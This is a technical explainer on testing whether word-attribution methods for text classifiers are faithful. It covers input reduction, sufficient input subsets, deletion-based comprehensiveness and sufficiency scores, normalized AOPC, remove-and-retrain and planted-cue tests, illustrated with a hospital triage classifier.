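Removing the least important word can shift the heatmap even when the classifier is working correctly. Suppose a classifier gives "No seizure, slept well" a 0.95 probability of being "not urgent". Deleting "no" lowers that probability to 0.10, so "no" scores 0.85. Deleting "seizure" leaves the probability at 0.95, so "seizure" scores 0 and is removed first. Deleting "no" then changes nothing, so its score drops from 0.85 to 0, even though the classifier was right at every step. A shifting heatmap shows that the words interact, which doesn't mean the model is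 faulty.

### Do newer models still do this?

Input reduction can also shorten questions to a few words without changing a pretrained transformer's prediction, at least in question answering. Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, repeated the experiment with BERT and XLNet on six datasets. SQuAD questions shrank from an average of 11.54 tokens to 2.32 with BERT and 2.65 with XLNet, and the averages on the other datasets were between one and three tokens. The most common result in SQuAD was an empty question, at 40%.

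BERT's confidence was higher on the reduced question than on the full SQuAD question in 85% of cases. This is partly a result of the method, because each step makes the deletion that leaves confidence highest. People gave exactly the right answer to 82.3% of the original questions, 32.0% of those reduced using BERT, 26.0% of those reduced using XLNet, and 17.0% of those shortened at random.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* that GPT, BERT and XLNet lose little performance when most of the input is missing. But they trained the models on such inputs, so we can infer little from their results about a model trained on complete texts.

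No direct test of input reduction on language models from 2024 or later has turned up, though one may exist, so it is unclear whether classifiers built on current models keep their predictions when the input is reduced to nonsense. A hospital could test its own classifier by reducing a few dozen short notes.

### Sufficient input subsets

Input reduction stops at the first deletion that would change the label. That can be too early, because the output sometimes falls and then rises again as more words go. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, avoid this problem with a more thorough search. They define a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of words that keeps the output at or above a chosen threshold when all the other words are masked. Their mask is the average word embedding. The search has three steps:

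1. Mask the word whose loss lowers the output least, and continue until every word is masked.
2. Starting from the fully masked text, restore the words in reverse order until the output reaches the threshold. The restored words are a sufficient subset.
3. Mask that subset in the original text and repeat the search on the remaining words. Stop when they can't reach the threshold.

In the toy note about a seizure, a threshold of 0.5 gives "convulsion" as one subset and "seizure" as another. "Febrile" and "fever" together reach only 0.3, so the search ends. Unlike input reduction, this search shows that the note contains two separate reasons for the label. At a threshold of 0.8, neither "convulsion" nor "seizure" is enough alone, and each subset contains one word for the seizure and one for the fever.

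Carter and colleagues prove that dropping any single word from a subset lowers the output below the threshold, though the text may contain a smaller subset that also reaches it. The method returns nothing if a fully masked text already reaches the threshold, because no particular words are responsible for the decision. Finding each subset in a 1,000-word note can take up to half a million runs of the classifier.

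They tried the method on beer reviews, using networks that predicted the aroma rating. For comparison, they took the same number of top-scored words from LIME, integrated gradients and a method that masks one word at a time. When the networks were given only those words, their predictions often fell short of the 0.85 threshold. This comparison favours their own method, which searches for exactly the property the test measures.

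The subsets from a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns of words, included "grapefruit mango pineapple" and "smell amazing wonderful", both sensible reasons for a high aroma rating. The network also relied on "delicious" and "very nice", which praise a beer without mentioning its smell. An LSTM relied more on combinations such as "complex aroma", so a developer could reasonably prefer it. One network's subsets were usually insufficient for the other, so a subset shows what a particular model relies on, not what the task requires.

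These examples show that this kind of search doesn't always leave nonsense, at least on single texts. However, a threshold of 0.85 is stricter than only requiring the label to stay the same, and probably preserves more of the meaning.

### What a senseless remnant shows

The low score of "Broncos" was correct, so the attribution method is not necessarily at fault. The experiments do refute the assumption that the top words in the first heatmap are the ones the model needs for its prediction. But the toy note also refutes that assumption, even though nothing is wrong with its classifier.

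#### Overconfidence

Feng and colleagues mainly blame overconfidence. Standard training rewards a model for giving the right label a probability close to 1 and never trains it to lower its confidence on broken text, so its confidence is unreliable on out-of-distribution inputs. Overfitting can't be the whole cause, because they got similar results with copies of the SQuAD model saved after every pass through the training data.

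Overconfidence explains why the model's confidence stays high as input reduction removes words, but it doesn't fully explain why the label stays the same. Input reduction stops when the label changes, however confident the model is. For a classifier with two labels, temperature scaling would make every prediction less confident without changing any label or the order of the deletions, so input reduction would leave the same words.

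The classifier also has to assign a label to every fragment, however short. If 80% of a hospital's notes are not urgent, a well-calibrated classifier could reasonably give an empty note a 0.80 probability of being "not urgent". Input reduction could then remove every word from many notes with that label without changing the prediction, even if the model has no fault. It is worth running the classifier on an empty text first, because the words left after reduction mean very little for whichever label it returns.

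Longpre and colleagues doubt the overconfidence explanation because input reduction leaves equally short remnants with pretrained transformers and older models, even though earlier studies found the transformers better calibrated. This objection is weak because good calibration on ordinary texts doesn't guarantee good calibration on two-word fragments.

#### Patterns in the data

A remnant that means nothing to people may still carry information about the label. Feng and colleagues gave 150 SNLI remnants from one network to a second network with a different architecture, which made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. A quirk of the first network wouldn't explain this agreement. Longpre and colleagues tested remnants across datasets. A model trained on one dataset, given remnants produced by a model trained on another, recovered 46.6% of the performance gap between randomly shortened questions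 and full ones. They conclude that the remnants don't merely reflect the biases of a single dataset.

The most direct test comes from image classification. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) kept only the 5% of pixels that mattered most to a trained network and trained new networks on those pixels alone. For one architecture, the new networks reached 92.49% accuracy on similarly reduced test images, compared with 92.52% for ordinary training on full images. When the 5% of pixels was chosen at random, accuracy was 50.25%. Four people shown the selected pixels identified 19.2% of the images.

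They conclude that the pixels carry real statistical signals, and that a faithful explanation of such a model ought to look nonsensical. One weakness in this argument is that a trained network selected the pixels to support its own prediction, so the selection itself may reveal the label. They also point out that Feng and colleagues did not check whether the words left after reduction were a statistical property of the dataset.

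#### What people expect

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argue that developers need faithful explanations more than plausible ones, because a model doesn't necessarily align with human intuition. Their argument is about explanations in general, but it also applies to input reduction. If an attribution indicates that the model needed only the word "did", the fact that "did" means nothing to a crowd worker is not evidence against it. Jacovi and Goldberg would exclude such human judgements from any test of faithfulness.

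This objection holds if the human experiments are meant to grade attribution methods, but the model's behaviour in the Broncos example is still a fault. The two teams practised in different places, so any reader would need to know which team the question is about, whatever their intuitions. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" also tests for this fault without relying on human judgement. If the model still answers "Stanford University", its answer doesn't depend on the team.

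The same check works for a triage classifier. If input reduction shrinks an urgent note to "pt", a developer can add "pt" to the notes of patients who are well and see whether the classifier labels those notes urgent. The check is necessary because input reduction shows only that the remaining words are enough on their own. The classifier may have relied on quite different words in the full note.

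### Training the model to be unsure

Feng and colleagues tried to fix the problem by teaching models to be uncertain about remnants. They reduced every training example and then trained the model further to maximise

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃))

The first sum rewards predicting the correct label y for each full text x, and the second rewards uncertainty on each remnant x̃. H is the entropy, −Σ p ln p over the labels. With three labels, it ranges from 0, when one label has all the probability, to 1.10, when all three are equally likely. λ controls the balance between the two sums and was 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI.

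| Task | Average remnant, in words | Accuracy on full texts |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | from 1.50 to 2.20 | from 85.71% to 85.72% |
| VQA | from 2.30 to 2.87 | from 61.61% to 61.54% |
| SQuAD | from 2.27 to 4.97 | from 77.41 to 78.03 |

Extra training on the reduced texts hardly changed accuracy on full texts. Before this training, a question about what Tesla did with a backer's money shrank to "did", and the model's confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Afterwards, the question shrank to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. Training on randomly shortened texts of the same lengths brought no such improvement, so it mattered which words were kept.

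People's scores on the reduced inputs rose from 31.72 to 51.61 for SQuAD and from 40.60 to 51.85 for VQA. For SNLI, the only ordinary classification task, average accuracy over the three labels rose by two points, to 49%, and accuracy on "neutral" fell slightly. The reduced SNLI inputs were still about two words long.

Longer remnants are also weak evidence of better attributions. The training penalises confidence on short remnants, so it is bound to make short remnants harder to find. The experiment did not test whether the new model's scores were more faithful.

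The remedy may also make models perform worse on unfamiliar data. Longpre and colleagues used a simpler version of it with BERT and tested the models on datasets they hadn't been trained on. The F1 score fell by an average of 2.7 points, compared with 0.2 on familiar data. The effect varied widely, and the model trained on SQuAD gained 3.1 points on questions with deliberately misleading passages. Longpre and colleagues suggest that some remnants contain useful signals that people can't interpret.

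Entropy training also conflicts with the training on masked copies that Hase and colleagues used to get the model used to missing words. They kept the original label on texts that had lost up to 95% of their tokens, whereas entropy training trains the model to be uncertain about very short texts. A hospital that wanted both would have to decide which fragments of a note still justify calling a patient urgent, because neither method by itself distinguishes a word like "seizing", which probably does, from one like "pt", which doesn't.

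## Scoring faithfulness by deleting words

Input reduction deletes the lowest-scored words until the classifier's predicted label changes. The standard tests of faithfulness also delete words in order of their scores, but they measure how far the classifier's confidence falls. If an attribution is faithful, deleting the highest-scored words should lower the confidence sharply, and keeping only those words should leave the confidence almost unchanged.

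DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned these two expectations into scores. For a set r of highlighted words,

comprehensiveness = f(y | x) − f(y | x without r)

sufficiency = f(y | x) − f(y | r alone)

where f(y | x) is again the probability of the label that the classifier predicts for the full text. Higher comprehensiveness is better, but lower sufficiency is better, so words that fully support the prediction on their own have a sufficiency of 0. Both scores can be negative. When DeYoung and colleagues tested a weak classifier on reports of clinical trials, keeping only the words with the highest gradient scores raised its confidence by an average of 0.138.

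An attribution gives every word a score and doesn't say where the highlighted set ends. DeYoung and colleagues suggest taking as many top words as human annotators marked on average in the same dataset. The alternative is to try several cut-offs and average the results. That average is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, which researchers first used for image classifiers. Here are invented figures for the triage line "Sudden chest pain, wife worried, no fever":

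| Top words | Latest word added | Confidence without them | Confidence with only them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| 1 | chest | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| 2 | pain | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| 3 | worried | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 4 | Sudden | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| 5 | fever | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 6 | wife | 0.29 | 0.96 |
| 7 | no | 0.30 | 0.94 |

With "chest pain" as the highlighted set, comprehensiveness is 0.94 − 0.48 = 0.46 and sufficiency is 0.94 − 0.88 = 0.06.

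The average depends on the convention used. Edin and colleagues average the fall in confidence over all seven deletions, which gives a comprehensiveness of 0.54. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) also counts the step before any deletion and divides by eight, which gives 0.48. DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and divide the total by six. For a seven-word line, this gives 0.14 if we round down the number of words to delete and 0.33 if we round it up. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the name AOPC for the fall in confidence at a single cut-off, averaged over texts. Two papers may therefore report comprehensiveness scores of 0.4 and 0.5 for equally good attributions.

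All of these versions use only the ranking of the words by score. Multiplying every score by ten would not change the results, so a doctor can't use these tests to check whether deleting "chest" lowers the confidence by the 0.31 shown in the heatmap.

### Perfect attributions with different scores

Edin and colleagues compare their additive toy model, whose weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, with one that has weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Call them the spread-out model and the concentrated model. Both output 1 for the full input, and both get a perfect explanation. The falls in output are:

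| Model and order of deletion | 1 feature | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread-out, highest first | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Concentrated, highest first | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Spread-out, lowest first | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Concentrated, lowest first | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.35 |

Deleting the highest-scored words first measures comprehensiveness, and deleting the lowest-scored words first measures sufficiency. The model that relies on fewer features does better on both measures, but only for that reason.

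Interactions between words also affect the scores. Edin and colleagues tried every order of deletion on their two models with interactions, which correspond to the toy notes about a seizure and a stiff neck. The average fall ranges from 0.325 to 0.6 for the seizure note, where either word of a pair is enough, and from 0.65 to 0.925 for the stiff-neck note, where both are needed. Even the worst possible attribution for the stiff-neck note therefore gets a higher comprehensiveness score than the best possible one for the seizure note.

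The ranking that gives the best comprehensiveness can also differ from the one that gives the best sufficiency. An attribution reaches the best comprehensiveness on the seizure note, 0.6, only if it ranks "seizure" and "convulsion" as the top two words, so that both are deleted early. It reaches the best sufficiency, 0.325, only if it ranks one of them first and a fever word second, because a second word for the seizure adds nothing. The Shapley values rank the two seizure words highest, which gives the best comprehensiveness but a sufficiency of 0.4.

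### Normalized AOPC

Edin and colleagues propose to rescale each score between the lowest and highest values that any order of deletion could produce for that model and text:

normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

(This follows the paper's algorithm. The printed equation subtracts the highest value in the numerator, which would give results between −1 and 0.) For both additive models, normalized comprehensiveness is now 1 and normalized sufficiency is 0, as they should be for perfect attributions.

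Finding the two limits is hard because twelve words can be deleted in 479 million different orders. Many of those orders pass through the same shortened texts, so storing the classifier's outputs would reduce the work to 4,096 runs, but a 30-word text would still need about a billion. Edin and colleagues therefore use a beam search for longer texts. It tries each word as the first deletion and keeps the B orders with the largest total fall so far. It then extends each of those by every remaining word, keeps the best B again, and repeats until no words are left. A second search keeps the smallest totals instead. Edin and colleagues double B until the limits stop changing.

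Researchers tested eight attribution methods on twelve public classifiers built on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 and trained to judge sentiment, sort news by topic or do natural language inference. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible comprehensiveness score averaged about 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second.

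They then used Kendall's correlation to compare the rankings before and after normalization. The correlation is 1 if every pair keeps its order and 0 if half of the pairs swap.

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
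| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI (inference) | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News (topics) | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalization usually changes the ranking of models more than the ranking of methods. The exceptions are sufficiency on SNLI, where the ranking of methods changes more, and comprehensiveness on SST-2, where the two change almost equally. Edin and colleagues nevertheless call the pattern consistent across all datasets.

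The method rankings are stable partly because, for one model and one text, normalization only subtracts a constant and divides by another, which can't change which of two methods scores higher. The order can change only when scores are averaged over many texts, because normalization gives more weight to texts with a narrow range of possible scores. A hospital choosing between LIME and leave-one-out for a single classifier can usually skip normalization, but it needs normalized scores to compare two classifiers, even two training runs of the same design. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared models on unnormalized scores, and they think those studies' conclusions may be wrong.

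Beam search needs about B × N² model runs for a beam of size B and a text of N tokens. With a beam of 5, a 512-token text needs 1.3 million runs, which take about ten minutes on a high-end graphics processor for a model the size of BERT. A beam of 5 was enough for most datasets, but AG-News needed a beam of 1,000 even though its texts are short. Edin and colleagues suspect that some groups of words affect the AG-News classifiers' output only when the whole group is deleted.

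In long notes, averaging comprehensiveness over every deletion hides how well an attribution orders the most important words, even after normalization. Suppose a classifier relies on 20 words of a 1,000-word note, and an attribution ranks those 20 first in random order. Confidence reaches its lowest point by the twentieth deletion and stays there for the other 980, so comprehensiveness is at least 98% of its maximum. A hospital would learn far more from separate scores at cut-offs of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 words than from an average over the whole note.

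### When the test is itself an attribution method

A deletion test assumes that a word matters if removing it changes the output. Leave-one-out makes the same assumption, and Ju and colleagues point out that AOPC with a single deleted token is leave-one-out. In their view, such a test measures how closely one attribution method resembles another rather than how faithful it is.

They demonstrated this with a BERT classifier of film reviews and three methods. Leave-one-out deleted words, input marginalization averaged over BERT's likely substitutes, and HEDGE scored a phrase by replacing the rest of the sentence with padding. When the test deleted the top 20% of words, leave-one-out scored highest with 0.541, ahead of marginalization with 0.477. When the test replaced those words with BERT's substitutes, marginalization scored highest with 0.391, ahead of leave-one-out with 0.378. Pham and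 colleagues had already found the same reversal. A third test replaced the low-scoring words with padding, and HEDGE scored highest. This result is weaker evidence of manipulation than the reversal, because the test changed which words were removed as well as how they were replaced.

Ju and colleagues conclude that nobody should use such tests to compare attribution methods, but their results allow a less drastic conclusion. HEDGE came last whether the test deleted the top words or replaced them, but the order of the other two methods depended on that choice.

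Zhou and Shah pushed the objection further. With two labels, no method can beat leave-one-out at finding the single word whose deletion changes the label, because it tries every word. If a researcher believes that comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure quality, the consistent thing to do is to search directly for the ranking with the best scores. Zhou and Shah did this with a beam search that maximised comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. On a RoBERTa classifier and film-review sentences averaging 19 words, they got:

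| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Direct search, beam of 100 | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random scores | 0.218 | 0.212 |

The search took 4.37 seconds per sentence, slightly less than LIME. With a beam size of 1, it took 0.38 seconds and still beat LIME on both scores.

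Zhou and Shah recommend the search as an attribution method, though its success could also be taken to show that the tests are worthless, since a method can win by aiming at them. They looked for two kinds of overfitting. If the search merely exploited the formula, it should do badly on related tests. But it needed to delete the fewest words to change the label, 25.2% of the sentence against 28.1% for LIME, and came close to leave-one-out at finding a single decisive word. It did worse than LIME at matching the order of the falls from deleting each word alone.

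The search might also have found words that matter only in one odd fragment of the sentence. In that case, shuffling the ranking slightly should lower its scores sharply, because each word would be deleted along with different words. Zhou and Shah tested this by adding random noise to the ranks. The search's scores fell a little faster than those of the other methods but stayed ahead, even when the noise had a standard deviation of four places.

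These replies show that the search isn't exploiting a quirk of one formula, but they can't establish that deletion is the right test, because the related tests and the shuffled rankings also delete words from the same classifier. For independent evidence, Zhou and Shah tested the search on classifiers trained on data with planted cues. It did about as well as the existing methods on some cues and failed to uncover others.

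How much the circularity matters depends on what the attribution is for. If a developer wants to know which words the classifier needs for its prediction, direct search finds them, and the other methods approximate that search. But if a doctor wants credit divided fairly between "seizure" and "convulsion", a high comprehensiveness score doesn't show whether SHAP or integrated gradients has done that.

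### Retraining after deletion

Some of the fall in confidence may come from the gaps in the text, which make it out-of-distribution. ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", avoids this problem by training a new classifier on texts with the same gaps. Pham and colleagues used a version of it to compare deleting words with replacing them. Researchers compute an attribution for every training and test text, mask the highest-scoring 10% of tokens in each, retrain the classifier and measure its accuracy. They repeat this in steps of 10 percentage points, up to 90%. If accuracy falls further than it does with randomly masked tokens, the attribution identified important tokens.

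*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) explains that the result is inconclusive if accuracy doesn't fall further. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it," for example, a classifier may rely on "great" alone, and a faithful attribution will then give "liked" a low score. After "great" is deleted, the retrained classifier learns to use "liked" and stays accurate, so the faithful attribution fails the test.

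Their recursive version recomputes the attribution after each round, using the newly trained classifier, and masks another 10%. The second round should catch "liked". They tested this on artificial data with 16 features, four of which carried the same information about the label. With a linear model's weights as the attribution, recursive ROAR gave the same curve as removing those four features first, and ordinary ROAR did worse.

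Madsen and colleagues then tested attention, gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients on eight datasets, with five training runs for each result. They used RoBERTa and an LSTM with attention, but tested attention scores only on the LSTM. Two of the datasets consist of highly repetitive hospital notes, labelled for anaemia and diabetes, that average more than 2,200 tokens. On the diabetes notes, the gradient scores passed only the recursive test, so ordinary ROAR alone would have provided no evidence for a method that does find important words.

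The most faithful method varied with the model and the task. Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients and was rarely worth the extra computation. RoBERTa received only the first 512 tokens of each note, so its results don't cover findings that appear later.

Retraining also changes what the test measures. The new classifier's accuracy shows whether the masked words carried information about the label that the remaining words couldn't replace, not whether the original classifier used them. If the original relied on "pt" and an attribution wrongly highlighted "seizure", masking "seizure" could still lower the accuracy of every retrained classifier, and the wrong attribution would pass the test. A retrained classifier can also learn the label from the positions of the masks if they tend to fall near the start of urgent notes and near the end of the others.

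With nine masking levels and five runs each, recursive ROAR requires training 45 new classifiers per attribution method and computing attributions for every training text at every level. Madsen and colleagues rule it out for slow methods such as SHAP and expect difficulty with large language models. Recursive ROAR is better suited to research on which methods work for a type of note than to routine checks on one hospital's classifier.

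### What a sufficiency score leaves open

Suppose a classifier is 0.94 confident about a note and 0.54 confident about "chest pain" alone. The sufficiency is the difference, 0.40, which may mean that "chest pain" is weak evidence or that the rest of the note is strong evidence. A sufficiency of 0 is also ambiguous, because a classifier that returns 0.94 even for an empty text would score 0 for any words.

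Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested whether low sufficiency identifies informative words. They used passages that people had marked as reasons for a label, in six datasets, with four models of 110 to 160 million parameters. If low sufficiency meant informative passages, the models should have been right more often on texts with low values. Overall, they did better on the tenth of texts with the highest values than on the tenth with the lowest, although the gap was small for some models and reversed in one case.

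Part of this could come from the formula itself. A model that classifies a text correctly usually starts with a high probability for the correct label, which can fall further when most of the text is removed. Kamp and colleagues interpret sufficiency as the effect of the surrounding words and propose calling it "contextual impact". The score was generally positive for BERT and negative for ModernBERT, a newer model of similar size, even though both were given the same human-marked passages. The difference must come from the models, which is another reason not to compare raw scores between them. The study didn't test attribution methods, but the same formula is used to score the words they highlight.

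### Keeping the amount of text equal

Some recent tests remove words at random, with probabilities that depend on the attribution scores. Zhao and Aletras introduced these soft deletion tests in 2023, and Zhao and Shan adapted them to generative language models in 2024. The tests use the sizes of the scores as well as their order. For the sufficiency version, each token's embedding survives with a probability equal to its score, which must lie between 0 and 1, and otherwise becomes a zero vector. For the comprehensiveness version, that is the probability of removal. The test then measures the distance D between the model's output on the full text and on the damaged copy:

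soft sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D_kept) / D₀

soft comprehensiveness = D_removed / D₀

D₀ is the distance when every embedding is zero. Higher is better for both, unlike ordinary sufficiency.

Huang and Chan (2026) found in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that a method can raise its soft sufficiency by giving every word a high score. On film reviews, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that answered "Positive" or "Negative", random scores kept an average of 80 words, while three gradient-based methods kept 18 to 21. Random scores got a soft sufficiency of 0.132, compared with 0.09 for the gradient methods, but had no such advantage on soft comprehensiveness.

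The correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. For example, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which lowers the average from 0.50 to 0.36. With the average fixed at π, every method keeps the same expected share of the text. Huang and Chan vary π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

With the correction, random scores had the lowest average soft sufficiency on both Llama and Mistral, a model of similar size. But on short film-review sentences, random scores had a soft comprehensiveness of 0.466 with Mistral, higher than for any of the eight attribution methods. Over all five datasets, they averaged 0.499 with Mistral, compared with 0.520 for the best method.

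That best method was Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention. It also led on Llama, with an average of 0.919, but only because of one question-answering dataset, where it scored 2.398. No score on the other four datasets exceeded 0.82. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55 and falls behind three other methods. Huang and Chan acknowledge that zeroed embeddings may still be unlike natural text. So controlling the amount of text removes one bias, but it leaves open whether these methods identify what a current language model relies on.

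### What to report with a deletion score

A deletion score needs a random baseline from the same classifier and texts. DeYoung and colleagues averaged their baseline over ten random orderings. On a fact-checking dataset, attention weights got a sufficiency of 0.122 (lower is better), the same as random scores, and gradients did worse than both at 0.136.

Readers also need to know what replaced the deleted words, since that choice can decide which method scores best. Testing two replacements is better than testing one, and a method's lead should be given little weight if it disappears with the second. Readers need the scoring formula too, including its cut-offs and divisor, because it can also affect the ranking.

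The full curve is worth printing beside the average. Madsen and colleagues note that the curve can show that a method is faithful only for the top 20% of tokens, which may be all a doctor looks at.

Uncertainty is easy to calculate and changes many conclusions. Suppose LIME beats leave-one-out by an average of 0.03 in comprehensiveness on 100 notes, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 across notes. The standard error is 0.02, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.07, and the hospital can't tell which method is better. With 1,000 notes and the same average difference, the interval would be about 0.02 to 0.04. Neither interval includes the variation from retraining the classifier, which the hospital would have to measure by repeating the test on several training runs.

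## Testing attributions where the right answer is known

Deletion scores rate an attribution by how the classifier's output changes when the text is altered, and the top-scoring method can change with the type of alteration. In a planted-cue test, researchers instead add an artificial cue to the training texts, confirm that the classifier has learned to rely on it, and check whether an attribution method ranks it first. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives this known answer as the test's advantage over human annotations, which can't show what the model relies on.

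### Planting a cue and confirming that the model uses it

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, set out a procedure for text classifiers:

1. Choose a type of cue, such as a single token that gives away the label.
2. Copy some of the training texts and insert the cue at random positions. Give each copy the label that the cue dictates, whatever the text says, and add the copies to the training data.
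3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Test both on new texts that all contain the cue. The first should be right almost every time and the second about half the time, because without the cue it can only guess.
5. Compute attributions for the first classifier on those texts and measure how highly they rank the cue.

The fourth step is essential because a cue can predict the label without the classifier using it. For example, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found in *UNMASK* that "never" was strongly associated with contradictions in an inference dataset, but they noted that a model trained on the data doesn't necessarily rely on the word. They used language models to edit such cues out of texts while preserving the meaning, and measured how much the classifier's probabilities changed. This confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten cues,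 but confirmed only six for RoBERTa. An attribution method should give a low score to a cue that RoBERTa ignores, even if the cue predicts the label well.

### Which methods found the cues

Bastings and colleagues planted three types of cue, using invented tokens such as "#0" and "#1" that appeared nowhere in the original texts:

- **Single token.** "#0" means one label and "#1" the other.
- **Token in context.** The same tokens determine the label only if a third special token is also present.
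- **Ordered pair.** Both tokens are present, and the label depends on which comes first.

For the two-token cues, they also inserted single special tokens into ordinary training texts without changing the labels, so neither token was informative by itself. The copies made each dataset 20% larger. The datasets were short film reviews averaging 20 tokens, film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not.

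They trained BERT and a bidirectional LSTM on every combination. These classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate on the test texts with cues, compared with 50% for classifiers trained on the original data. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points on average, so the classifiers had learned the cue in addition to the real task.

The main measure is precision, the share of the k highest-scored tokens that belong to the cue, where k is the number of tokens in the cue. A method that finds only one token of a pair gets 0.5. These are the results for the long film reviews, which are the closest of the three to clinical notes in length:

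| Method | BERT, single | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered | LSTM, single | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Mean of the gradient | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
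| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

(Integrated gradients explained the raw score in 1,000 steps. Its informative baseline was the mask token for BERT and the unknown-word token for the LSTM. LIME replaced words with the unknown-word token.)

For BERT, the size of the gradient was clearly the best method, with a precision of at least 0.96 in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and cue. On the LSTM, the same method usually found only one token of a pair, and on the toxicity data its precision was 0.37 even for a single token. No method was best for every combination on the LSTM. For example, gradient times input was best for ordered pairs in short reviews, and LIME with deletion was best for tokens in context in the toxicity data.

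Small choices within a method mattered as much as the choice of method. The first two rows of the table use the same gradients and differ only in how they combine the values for a token's embedding into one score. A mean lets positive and negative values cancel. For integrated gradients on BERT, explaining the probability instead of the raw score lowered precision on single tokens in the toxicity data from 0.70 to 0.28, whereas increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference. LIME needed about 1,000 altered copies of a text. Its precision on tokens in context in short reviews was 0.88 when the unknown-word token replaced removed words, 0.62 when the mask token did, and 0.63 when the words were simply deleted. Bastings and colleagues suspect that the mask token did worse because the classifier was not trained on the task with it.

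A method with fairly high precision can still rank part of a cue far below the top. On the long reviews, LIME had a precision of 0.77 for BERT's token in context, but a reader would have had to go through the top 97 tokens on average to find both parts of the cue. A developer who looks at the ten highest-scored words would often see only half of the rule and misunderstand it. Even if a method scored perfectly, its heatmap wouldn't show that the order of a pair matters, since it shows only which words have high scores.

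All of these figures come from a single training run per classifier, and the study didn't include SHAP, leave-one-out or attention. The strong result for gradient size on BERT may be partly due to the invented tokens, whose embeddings had no meaning before training. It also doesn't support recommending gradients in general, because Basu and Chakraborty found faulty gradient scores in newer language models.

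### Removing every other reason for the label

A classifier can ignore a planted cue that predicts the label perfectly if the rest of the text also predicts the label. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this flaw in an earlier test with images of dogs and birds. The test assumed that a model relied on the background, but a model trained on those images could also do well using only the animals.

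To solve this, they make the original labels unreliable by keeping each one with probability r and flipping it otherwise. They then plant a cue that matches the new label. Without the cue, no two-label classifier can have an expected accuracy above the larger of r and 1 − r. At r = 0.5, the original text doesn't help predict the new label, so a classifier that gets 97% of 1,000 test texts right must be using the cue.

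In one test on text, researchers gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. An LSTM with attention learned to label over 97% of the reviews correctly, which it could do only by using the articles. A good attribution would therefore give the articles nearly all the credit, but they received 8.6% of the attention, close to their 7.9% share of the words.

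In a harder version, the articles in one half of each review matched the label, while those in the other half were chosen regardless of it. Over 11 training runs, the informative articles received an average of 15.9% of the attention when they were in the first half, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. When they were in the second half, they received 12.0%, slightly less than the 12.6% that went to the uninformative articles. One of the early runs put almost all its attention on the informative articles, so a researcher who trained only that model would have thought attention worked well.

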